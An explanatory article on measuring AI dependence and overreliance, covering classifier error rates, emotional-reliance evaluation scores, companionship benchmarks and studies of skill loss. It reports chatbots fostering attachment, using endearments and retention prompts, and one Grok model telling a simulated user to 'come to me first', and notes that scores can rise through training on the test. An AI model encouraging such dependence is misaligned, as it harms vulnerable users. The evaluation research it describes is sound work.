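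Phang and colleagues compared the results of their 25 classifiers with what users said about themselves in a pop-up survey. Five of the classifiers covered broad themes such as loneliness, problematic use and potential dependence. The survey received 4,076 replies, but only about 400 respondents had enough English conversations to analyse. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the broad classifiers more often. This is useful evidence that the classifiers detect something users would recognise, but considering ChatGPT a friend is a sign of attachment and does not establish impairment. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, and voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey may have missed many of the people it was meant to reach.

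Nguyen and colleagues did the most thorough human labelling, with three to five annotators for each chat history. The annotators agreed fairly well on most behaviours, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers then tested three open-source language models as detectors and judged 12 of the 14 behaviours detectable.

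The two failures were returning compulsively to the AI and no longer needing to talk to other people. These are among the behaviours closest to dependence, but they occurred only once and five times. Compulsive return also had the lowest agreement between annotators. It is hard to see in a transcript, and usage logs would probably be a better source. (One of the paper's senior authors sits on OpenAI's expert council on well-being.)

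### False alarms

A classifier's specificity is the share of unaffected users it does not flag, or 100% minus its false-positive rate. Suppose 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) show signs of dependence in their chats. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% would flag 1,200 of them.

| | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Affected users flagged | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Affected users missed | 300 | 300 |
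| Unaffected users flagged | 999 | 9,985 |
| All flagged users | about 2,200 | about 11,200 |
| Share of flags that are right | 55% | 11% |

A drop of less than one percentage point in specificity multiplies the uncorrected count by five. Sensitivity affects the count much less. If it fell from 80% to 70%, the classifier would flag only 150 fewer people. Simulations in *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) show the same pattern for rare conditions in general.

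Detectors that do well in a test can therefore fail in use. Nguyen and colleagues used test sets with one positive example for every four negatives. There, if a detector found 80% of cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, 80% of its flags would be correct, which would meet their standard for satisfactory performance. Among a million users with a prevalence of 0.15%, the same detector would flag about 51,000 people, about 2% of them correctly. Nguyen and colleagues say their results should not be read as precision at natural prevalence.

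A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct the count with the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, the same one used for questionnaires. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9% (a false-positive rate of 0.1%), the classifier flags 0.22% of users, and the correction gives (0.0022 − 0.001) / (0.80 − 0.001) = 0.0015, or 0.15%. With a specificity of 99%, it flags 1.12% of users, and the correction again gives 0.15%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to language models used as judges and estimates both error rates from human-labelled examples.

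The correction works only if the company knows the specificity very precisely. Suppose the classifier flags 0.22% of users and the company believes its specificity is 99.9%. If the specificity is really 99.95%, the true rate is 0.21%. If it is 99.8%, the true rate is about 0.02%. An assumed specificity of 99.7% gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, but this zero means only that false alarms could account for all the flags, not that nobody is affected.

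To estimate specificity, the company might label 1,000 unaffected users and find that the classifier wrongly flags one of them. It would then estimate specificity at 99.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 99.4% to almost 100%. The true prevalence could be anything from zero to about 0.27%. To get within 0.03 percentage points of the true prevalence, the company would need to label roughly 67,000 unaffected users, even if it knew the sensitivity exactly.

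None of the published tests is large enough to establish a very low false-positive rate. If a classifier makes no false alarms in *n* cases, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For the 50 conversations that Sharma and colleagues labelled, that limit is 6%. One of Nguyen and colleagues' detectors, for messages in which users said that the AI made them feel less alone, had a perfect score, but they tested it on only seven positive and 140 negative examples, so it could still wrongly flag up to about 2% of other messages.

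Reviewers can reduce the problem by checking the flagged users. If they examine 1,000 of the 2,200 and confirm 55%, the company can estimate that between about 1,130 and 1,270 of the flagged users show signs of dependence. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, similarly applies the correction only to reports that an initial search has picked out, because the corrected count for all reports "becomes meaningless" at a rate near one in a thousand. Neither method finds the 300 people the classifier missed. To account for them, reviewers would also have to sample unflagged users, concentrating on borderline cases and weighting the results as Pinterest does.

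OpenAI acknowledges that its system must tolerate some false positives, but in its announcement it gives no error rates and does not say whether the 0.15% is a corrected figure. If it is uncorrected, one false alarm per 667 users would produce it even if no users were affected. Dobi and colleagues recommend applying the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, which here would be one false alarm in about 6,700 users.

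### A week or a year

A weekly rate of 0.15% is compatible with very different yearly rates. In a fixed user base, if the same people show signs of dependence every week, the yearly rate is also 0.15%. If nobody shows signs in more than one week, the yearly rate is 52 × 0.15% = 7.8%. If affected people show signs in ten weeks of the year on average, it is 0.78%.

These possibilities call for different responses. The first would mean that a small group has a lasting problem. The second could mean that many people rely on a chatbot for a week after a breakup and then stop, which few researchers would call dependence.

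A company can find out which is closer to the truth by linking each user's results from week to week. Phang and colleagues did this for heavy users with at least 14 days of activity and found that the signs stayed level or declined for most of them and increased for a small group. Reporting how many users showed signs in, say, eight of the past 12 weeks would reveal more about dependence than results from any single week.

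Counting every user flagged at least once in a year as dependent would not work. A classifier with a weekly specificity of 99.9% and independent errors would flag about 5% of unaffected users at least once. Requiring flags in several weeks removes most random errors, but not systematic ones. For example, a poor classifier might flag a novelist every week because they draft love scenes with a chatbot every evening.

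### What conversations leave out

Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 of their 155 chat histories by hand because they consisted only of role-play. This is impractical for millions of conversations, so a company would also need a role-play classifier, which would make its own errors. Role-play is difficult to separate even by hand, and one of the 12 histories in which they found harm centred on a fictional breakup. Excluding all fiction would miss some people who express real attachment through a character. Sharma and colleagues exclude role-play from dependency but count some romantic role-play as moderate attachment.

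Many people who depend on AI never write anything that reveals their dependence. A student who cannot start an essay alone may type only "write an introduction about the French Revolution". Someone who stays up until 3 a.m. talking to an AI companion may never mention the job they are about to lose. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the Claude study that it sees only snapshots and cannot directly confirm harm.

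The Rogan-Gladen correction does not solve this problem, because the sensitivity it uses is the share of *visible* cases that the classifier finds. Reviewers can label only what they can read. If 0.15% of users are dependent but only 30% of them write anything revealing in a given week, a perfectly applied correction would give a rate of 0.045%. To estimate the missing 70%, the company would have to survey or interview users whose chats show no signs.

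Measured rates of dependence can also change because people become more or less willing to write about their lives. Sharma and colleagues found rising rates of attachment, dependency and related conditions in conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether users had become more vulnerable, more open about it, or more likely to rate such conversations. A new model might lower the measured rate even if users' lives had not changed. For example, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to encourage real-world connection when users say they prefer ChatGPT to people, and some users may stop saying so in response.

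Error rates can also differ between languages. Phang and colleagues analysed only English conversations, and Sharma and colleagues tested their classifier only in English before applying it to a random sample of Claude's consumer traffic. Suppose half of a company's users write in other languages, and the false-positive rate is 0.1% in English but 0.3% elsewhere. If the company corrects all its results with the English rate, it will report a prevalence of 0.27% when the true figure is 0.15%.

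Better validation conflicts with privacy. In the OpenAI and Anthropic studies, software classified the conversations and no researcher read the main samples. This protects users, but nobody can check whether a flag is right. Dobi and colleagues advise estimating error rates on a random sample from the same traffic, since rates estimated from a convenient set of examples may be wrong. For a chatbot, this would mean asking randomly chosen users to let trained reviewers read their conversations, and people with the most to hide would probably refuse most often.

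Flags attached to named accounts are also sensitive records, even when they are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a company should require stronger evidence for more intrusive interventions, and that automated detection alone should not justify drastic ones. If the classifier's specificity were 99.9%, a company that sent all 2,200 flagged users a reminder to take a break would mildly annoy about 1,000 people who had shown no signs of dependence. If it locked the accounts instead, those people would wrongly lose access.

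## Testing whether a model encourages dependence

A company can look for signs of dependence in users' chats only after people have started using a model. To find problems before release, it can run offline evaluations, which test the model on prepared or simulated conversations. The company first writes a policy describing acceptable and unacceptable replies, then collects difficult prompts and has the model answer them. A second language model, the grading model, checks whether each answer follows the policy, and the score is the share that do.

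In an example OpenAI has published of the kind of reply it wants, a user writes that they prefer talking to AIs over real people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there to add to the good things people give them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. A reply agreeing that people are disappointing would presumably break the policy.

The simplest tests use a fixed conversation and grade only the model's final reply. Others have a language model play the user, so that each user message responds to the tested model's last reply. Simulated users can reveal a model that responds sensibly at first but gives in after ten messages of pleading. Both kinds of test measure the model's behavior and don't measure whether its users become dependent.

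### OpenAI's emotional reliance scores

OpenAI introduced its emotional reliance test in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, scored 0.507. The version that replaced it on October 3 scored 0.976. (System cards are the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with new models.)

The test had more than 1,000 conversations, far too many for chance to explain the rise. But OpenAI built it around cases its existing models handled badly, which put the August version at a disadvantage. If a teacher makes an exam out of questions that one pupil got wrong last term, most classmates will beat that pupil even if they are no better at the subject. The October version was probably better, since OpenAI estimates that replies breaking the policy also became about 80% less common in real conversations, compared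 with the 95% fall implied by the test scores.

Clinicians saw a smaller improvement, but they compared the October version with an older model, GPT-4o. They found 42% fewer undesired answers in a sample of 507. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, so the fall could be from 50% to 29% or from 10% to 5.8%.

The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, across emotional reliance and two other mental health topics. This is hard to reconcile with a compliance rate of 97%, because if each clinician disapproved of only 3% of replies, any two of them would disagree about at most 6%. Some of the disagreement may arise because the clinicians were also rating GPT-4o's replies, and perhaps harder conversations, but they probably still disapproved of more of the new model's replies than the grading model did.

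Scores also depend on the version of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports a score of 0.688 for the August version of GPT-5 Instant, but the same version had scored 0.507 in the first results, published 16 days earlier. That 18-point difference is larger than most of the differences OpenAI has since reported between models. OpenAI now warns that its policies, graders and prompts change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from different system cards. Each row below compares two models on the same test.

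| Published | Test of emotional reliance | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Difficult real conversations | GPT-5 Instant (August): 0.507 | GPT-5 Instant (October): 0.976 |
| November 2025 | Difficult real conversations | GPT-5 Instant (October): 0.986 | GPT-5.1 Instant: 0.945 |
| November 2025 | Difficult real conversations | GPT-5 Thinking: 0.812 | GPT-5.1 Thinking: 0.785 |
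| July 2026 | Real voice prompts | Advanced Voice Mode: 0.88 | GPT-Live-1: 0.82 |
| July 2026 | Synthetic voice prompts | Advanced Voice Mode: 0.72 | GPT-Live-1: 0.91 |
| August 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.5 Instant (June): 0.989 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.961 |
| August 2026 | Stricter standards for under-18s | GPT-5.5 Instant (June): 0.937 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.921 |

GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly lower than its predecessor on OpenAI's offline tests, but it did better in an early trial with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that improvement. OpenAI explains that the offline tests are closer to a worst case because they typically use very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly. A new model might be worse at recovering from such a conversation but less likely to behave badly in the first place.

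The two voice tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) gave opposite results. One used real prompts from users who had agreed to share their recordings, and the other used synthetic prompts that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted to speech. OpenAI says that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, with users who keep pushing the model towards unsafe replies, and that gains on the synthetic prompts may not carry over to them. If OpenAI also used those policies to train GPT-Live, the model may have learned only to recognise textbook cases.

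In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which describes the August 2026 update, the simulated-user score is the share of individual messages that follow the policy. The score fell from 0.989 to 0.961, so the share of messages breaking the policy more than tripled, from 1.1% to 3.9%. If violations were independent, 55% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one, compared with 20% before. Violations probably cluster in particular conversations, which would make both figures lower. OpenAI considered the two models largely comparable on this test and saw no rise in undesirable replies when it tried the new one with real users. It said it would investigate why its offline and live results differed.

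OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, both with simulated users and under the standards for under-18s. Sol's August version had scored below GPT-5.5 Instant, the model ChatGPT's users had in June, so this result does not establish that Astra is better than GPT-5.5 Instant.

### How many prompts a test needs

OpenAI says that GPT-Live-1's fall from 0.88 to 0.82 on real voice prompts was not statistically significant, but it does not say how many prompts it used. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether the test was reassuring or just too small. If each model answers *n* independent prompts, the standard error of the difference between the scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ is

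√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the observed difference.

| Prompts per model | Standard error | 95% interval for the change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | From a fall of 16 points to a rise of 4 | No |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | From a fall of 9 points to a fall of 3 | Yes |

The fall becomes statistically significant at about 270 prompts per model. With 100 prompts, the result is compatible with both no change and a rise in the share of bad replies from 12% to 28%. A company that reported only "not significant" would hide the possible rise.

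The calculation changes if both models answer the same prompts. Suppose there are 100 prompts, and the new model fails six that the old one passed and passes none that the old one failed. The score again falls from 0.88 to 0.82, but a test for paired results gives a *p*-value of 0.03, which is significant by the usual standard. If the new model instead fails 15 that the old one passed and passes nine that the old one failed, the score falls by the same amount, but the *p*-value is 0.31. A company should therefore report how many prompts changed in each direction.

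Prompts also provide less information when they resemble each other. If a company writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one ten times, it has 1,000 prompts, but a model that fails one wording will often fail the others. The effective number of prompts is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of wordings per scenario and *r* is the correlation between results within a scenario. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 prompts are worth about 182, and the fall from 0.88 to 0.82 is no longer significant. The same applies to several replies from one conversation.

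So a score should come with at least the number of prompts, the number of distinct scenarios and an interval. OpenAI already gives 95% intervals in the Astra card for some tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

### Independent tests of companionship

Other large AI companies do not seem to publish a directly comparable score with each release, so comparisons between companies depend mostly on outside researchers.

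Some tests use single messages. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) describes a set of 100 prompts, including 18 on emotional over-attachment and 18 on social isolation. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) had three language models write 368 prompts based on 53 Reddit posts about AI companions. All four models tested encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries.

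Tests that use a single message miss behaviour that appears only later in a conversation. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) used five-turn conversations to look for 14 humanlike behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings. For nine of them, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn.

In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) put models under more pressure by having a language model play four adults, including a student and a recently widowed retiree. Over conversations of up to 12 turns, these users became more attached to the chatbot, more dependent on it, or more convinced that it was like a person. Conversations without this escalation served as a control. Grading models rated each reply from 0 for maintaining a boundary to 3 for actively reinforcing the user's behaviour. Among eight models from Anthropic,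 OpenAI, Google and xAI, average ratings ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older version of Grok. A newer Grok model told one simulated user to "come to me first" because it was always available and would save them time.

The researchers used two grading models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which ranked the tested models almost identically. But the two graders' scores led to different conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons between escalating and ordinary conversations. In seven of these, the scores differed on whether escalation made replies better or worse. The Anthropic grader gave 52% of replies a 0, while the OpenAI grader gave only 9% a 0 and mostly gave a 1. Singh and colleagues had no human ratings to show which grader was more accurate. A company could probably use such a test to rank models, but not to measure how much worse one is than another.

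Grading models can also score systems from their own company too highly. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) found in *CompanionBench* that this bias added 0.2 to 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. In the study by Singh and colleagues, the main grader was a Claude model and the two Claude models did best. The OpenAI grader produced nearly the same ranking, though, so this bias is unlikely to be the main reason for their lead.

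The largest of these projects, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), covers many effects of AI besides dependence. It tested ten models in simulated conversations of up to six turns. In conversations testing for 12 harmful behaviours related to emotional dependence, the models avoided the tested behaviour only 35% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, avoiding it in 43 of 72 conversations (60%). If those 72 conversations were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, but they are not, because there were six for each behaviour, so the true margin is wider.

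GPT-5.6 Luna was one of the ten models, so it scored 60% at most. OpenAI gave a version of the same model a score of 0.965 for emotional reliance in tests with simulated users. Counting messages instead of conversations explains only part of this gap, since at a rate of 0.965 per message, about 81% of conversations with six replies would contain no violation. The rest probably comes from different definitions of failure. In the tests by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, models got through a conversation without inviting the user to continue or come back only 1.7% of the time, and they often failed for using terms of endearment.

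### What counts as a healthy reply

OpenAI's example of a good reply might fail by that standard, because it ends with a question and tells the user that ChatGPT can be there anytime they want to talk. Kaffee and colleagues likewise treat unnecessary follow-up questions as a strategy for retaining users, and say that a phrase like "I'm always here to listen" makes a model seem like a constant companion. A reply can therefore comply with one policy and break another, and testing more prompts will not resolve the disagreement.

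The policies differ partly because they distinguish attachment from dependence differently. OpenAI's covers both unhealthy dependence and unhealthy attachment. Sharma and colleagues use a separate dependency scale that doesn't count preferring AI to other resources that remain available and functional, so the user who prefers AIs to real people may be attached without being dependent. Encouraging this user to see friends could be good advice, or patronising if they have just come home from a party they didn't enjoy.

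Of the four models Kaffee and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to direct users to other people when they talked about love or friendship with an AI. When users mentioned anxiety, grief or loneliness, it set boundaries as rarely as any of the four. In one case it told a user with anxiety and depression that their feelings were valid, while another model recommended a mental health professional. The researchers worry that models set fewer boundaries when users are most vulnerable. But someone who has just said they are depressed may need to feel heard before they are willing to see a professional, and a test that grades one reply cannot show whether the model would have recommended one next.

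Warm replies may also help some users, though the evidence Singh and colleagues summarise is mixed. Several studies link AI companionship with greater loneliness on average, while two others found that chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. In another study, some Replika users said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. A company that trained its model to avoid every sign of affection might improve its score but take away something these people valued.

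Singh and colleagues reply that their simulated users end up isolated and almost totally dependent, so encouraging them is wrong whichever side of the debate you take. This is a good defence of testing extreme cases, but it does not justify penalising a pet name in an otherwise ordinary conversation.

Liu and colleagues instead scored models on how well they provide companionship. Their simulated users reveal more about themselves only if the model earns their trust. In an example the researchers wrote, a woman is frightened of getting married, and the warmest reply calls her fear normal and promises that she will be happy. She withdraws, because she is tired of hearing that she is overthinking it. When a more restrained reply takes her fear seriously, she explains that she is afraid of losing control of her life. Across 28 systems, the most common failing was offering warmth in place of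 real support, and models designed for role-play ranked near the bottom. If real users react in the same way, a model can become less flattering without becoming less helpful. However, Liu and colleagues did not compare the models with human counsellors, and they warn that "a high score is no safety warrant".

### Why a better score may not mean less harm

Most of these tests use unusually difficult conversations, and OpenAI repeatedly warns that its error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A model can improve on hard cases while getting worse overall. Suppose a model has 1,000 difficult conversations and a million ordinary ones each day. An update reduces the share of difficult conversations with a bad reply from 50% to 2%, but raises the share of ordinary ones from 0.1% to 0.2%. The test score rises from 50% to 98%, while the total number of conversations with a bad reply rises from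 1,500 to 2,020. The update might still be worthwhile, because a bad reply probably does more damage to someone who is already struggling. To find out, the company would have to measure both kinds of conversation.

Training can also raise a model's score without improving its behavior outside the test. OpenAI uses the same detailed guides to teach its models how to respond and to track their performance, and it says its simulated users have helped it improve the models. This is a sensible way to fix known problems, but it makes later scores harder to interpret. For its jailbreak tests of Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data. It could do the same for emotional reliance by having outsiders create prompts and simulated users that its training teams never see.

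Simulated users may not behave like real ones either. Experts who reviewed 86 conversations for Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found the simulated user at least somewhat realistic in 81% of them, but judged that it put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71%. Singh and colleagues instructed their simulated users to keep escalating whatever the chatbot replied, and never to have a moment of insight. This is a demanding test of whether a model holds its position, but it rules out the best possible outcome, in which the user reconsiders and calls a friend.

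### Connecting scores to users

The easiest improvement would be to check the grading model by having clinicians and ordinary users rate a random sample of the replies it has scored, without seeing its verdicts. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the majority view of outside experts matched their grader's in 83% of the cases the experts reviewed, across several topics. A company should publish this rate of agreement for emotional reliance in particular, along with how often the experts agreed with each other.

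A test should also check its simulated users against real ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025) proposes checking whether simulated messages resemble those that people write, and whether simulated and real users give similar ratings to the same AI systems. The second check matters more for dependence, because a simulator with an unconvincing style is still useful if it correctly identifies the models that give in to real users.

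Researchers then have to establish that the graded behaviour affects people. The study of humanlike behaviour began to do this by having 1,101 people talk to either a highly or a minimally humanlike system, to see whether the behaviours the graders counted were associated with how humanlike the systems seemed to users. But people can find a chatbot humanlike without depending on it, so a similar study of dependence would need to measure a different outcome and last much longer than one conversation.

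The strongest evidence would come from trials that randomly assign people to versions of a model with different scores. Researchers would follow them for months and measure failed attempts to cut down on use, time with friends, and trouble at work or school. They should include at least three versions, to see whether larger differences in score go with larger differences in these outcomes. They should also report results separately for people who were lonely at the start, who may be harmed most by a model that encourages dependence and also by one that becomes less warm. If people using a version that scores 0.82 do as well as those using one that scores 0.97, the score measures compliance with the company's policy but not a risk to its users.

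## Scoring overreliance by what people can do

Many tasks have a right answer, so researchers can check whether a user accepted a wrong diagnosis or approved faulty code, whatever the user feels about the AI. They can also take the AI away and test what the user can do alone. Questionnaires about relying on AI for decisions, such as the instrumental half of the LLM-D12, provide neither kind of evidence. Tests of emotional reliance compare a chatbot's replies with a policy, and people disagree about what that policy should say because there is no right answer to how attached a user should be to a companion.

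*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as relying on language models beyond their warranted capabilities, either by accepting incorrect outputs or by inappropriately delegating decisions. This makes overreliance a behavior rather than a feeling. A lawyer may distrust chatbots but still file an AI-written brief unchecked because the deadline is in an hour. If the brief cites cases that don't exist, the lawyer has overrelied on AI despite distrusting it.

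### Error rates

The opposite error is underreliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as rejecting correct AI advice. A study can express both errors as rates:

overreliance rate = wrong AI answers accepted / wrong AI answers shown

underreliance rate = right AI answers rejected / right AI answers shown

Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 80 of them correctly. Ana accepts every answer. Ben accepts 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and Carla accepts 60 right answers and 18 wrong ones.

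| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 100% | 78% | 78% |
| Overreliance rate | 20/20 = 100% | 6/20 = 30% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Underreliance rate | 0/80 = 0% | 8/80 = 10% | 20/80 = 25% |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 86% | 62% |

On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so Ben gets 72 + 14 = 86 questions right, more than the AI alone. Carla gets 62 right and would have done better by accepting every answer. A company that tracked only how often people accept the AI's answers could not tell Ben and Carla apart.

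With open-ended questions, Ben also has to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, so being good at spotting errors may not raise his score. If he finds the right answer for only seven of the 14 wrong answers he rejects, he ends up with 79 right, one fewer than Ana.

Neither rate shows whether the AI changed anyone's mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) compares users' final answers with the ones they gave before seeing the AI's. It counts overreliance only when a user was right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. Suppose Ben had already made four of his six mistakes before he saw the AI's answers. That means he was right at first on 16 of the 20 questions that the AI got wrong, and he switched on two of them, a rate of 12.5%. The 30% rate measures how often Ben fails to catch the AI's errors, while the 12.5% rate measures how often the AI leads him into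 an error he would not have made alone. Answering first may make people think harder than usual. To test for this, a study could ask only half its participants to answer first.

### Mistakes, missed learning and lost skills

A student who wants to learn algebra might copy 100 correct solutions from a chatbot. Error rates would show no overreliance because the student accepted no wrong answers, but the copying works against the student's aim. Researchers therefore need to distinguish immediate errors from failure to learn a new skill and from loss of an existing one.

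Immediate errors show up while people are using AI, but the effects on skill require a test without it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes *K*₀ for a person's unaided ability before a period of AI use and *K*₁ for their ability afterwards. The change is

Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

Suppose beginners score 20% on a test before a course. Those who study with AI reach 50%, and those who study without it reach 67%. The AI users have learned less but have not lost skill. If experienced workers fall from 80% to 70% after a year with AI, while similar workers without AI stay at 80%, the AI users have lost skill. A single test at the end would show the AI users behind in both cases.

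The quality of work done with AI reveals neither problem. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave randomly chosen consultants access to ChatGPT and trained them to use it for data science tasks outside their expertise. These consultants scored higher on the tasks than a control group, but the researchers found no evidence that the consultants were better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT afterwards. Fan points out that usage logs have the same limitation, because they record tasks and outputs but not what a person could do alone.

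### Learning with AI help

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. The 52 participants used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50% and the control group 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster at the coding tasks.

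The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, but with so few people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The gap was largest for debugging questions, perhaps because the median programmer in the control group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. If so, people who learn with AI might later accept more faulty code from it, because they are worse at debugging and less likely to notice the mistakes.

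Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Twelve participants relied on it to write or debug their code, and they fell into three groups that each averaged below 40% on the quiz. Another 12 asked it about concepts or for explanations, and their groups averaged 65% or more. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who delegated may have cared less about learning Trio. Participants received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to care.

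Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked whether people also give up sooner after using AI. (This is a different team from CompanionBench's.) Participants practised fractions or reading comprehension, alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more questions to do unaided. Participants could skip any question, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

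| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first version probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but kept those in the AI group who got their answers from GPT-5. In the second version, they based exclusions on a test given before practice, and the gap in solved problems fell from 17 points to six. About half of the remaining gap came from skipped problems and half from wrong answers. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant in this version, although it was in the reading experiment.

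These results are better evidence of missed learning than of lost skill. In the second version, the control group had just worked through 11 fraction problems, while 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for the answers. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they could not tell whether the effect would last until the next day. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui that suggests such effects can last. Students who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

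AI help does not always impair learning. In another trial that Fan describes, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised 211 students' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students one of two maths tutors built on the same model. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than a control group on a later exam without AI, but those whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable deficit. A company could therefore reduce the harm by changing how its product helps, without training a new model.

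### Losing an existing skill

The best-known evidence that AI can erode an existing skill comes from doctors looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the system was used. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

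The doctors may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even when they used AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Or the doctors may have become less attentive whether the AI was on or off.

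*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of colonoscopies before, 31.5% during and 30.0% after. Less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but had no significant gain or loss after it was removed.

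The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian study also can't rule out a moderate loss, since its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Among the less experienced, ordinary learning over many months could have hidden some loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

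In a letter about that study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may be reallocating their skills. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths might concentrate on exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. This could help patients while the AI works, but the doctor would miss more growths if the AI failed. In the same correspondence, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their own work as hypothesis-generating.

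### When relying on AI is sensible

Overreliance rates are hard to estimate for accurate systems because they make so few errors. To estimate a rate near 30% to within five percentage points, researchers have to show people about 320 wrong answers. That takes about 32,000 questions if the AI is wrong 1% of the time, or 1,600 if the researchers plant errors in 20% of answers. But people who keep seeing errors are likely to become suspicious, so they may overrely less in the study than in daily life.

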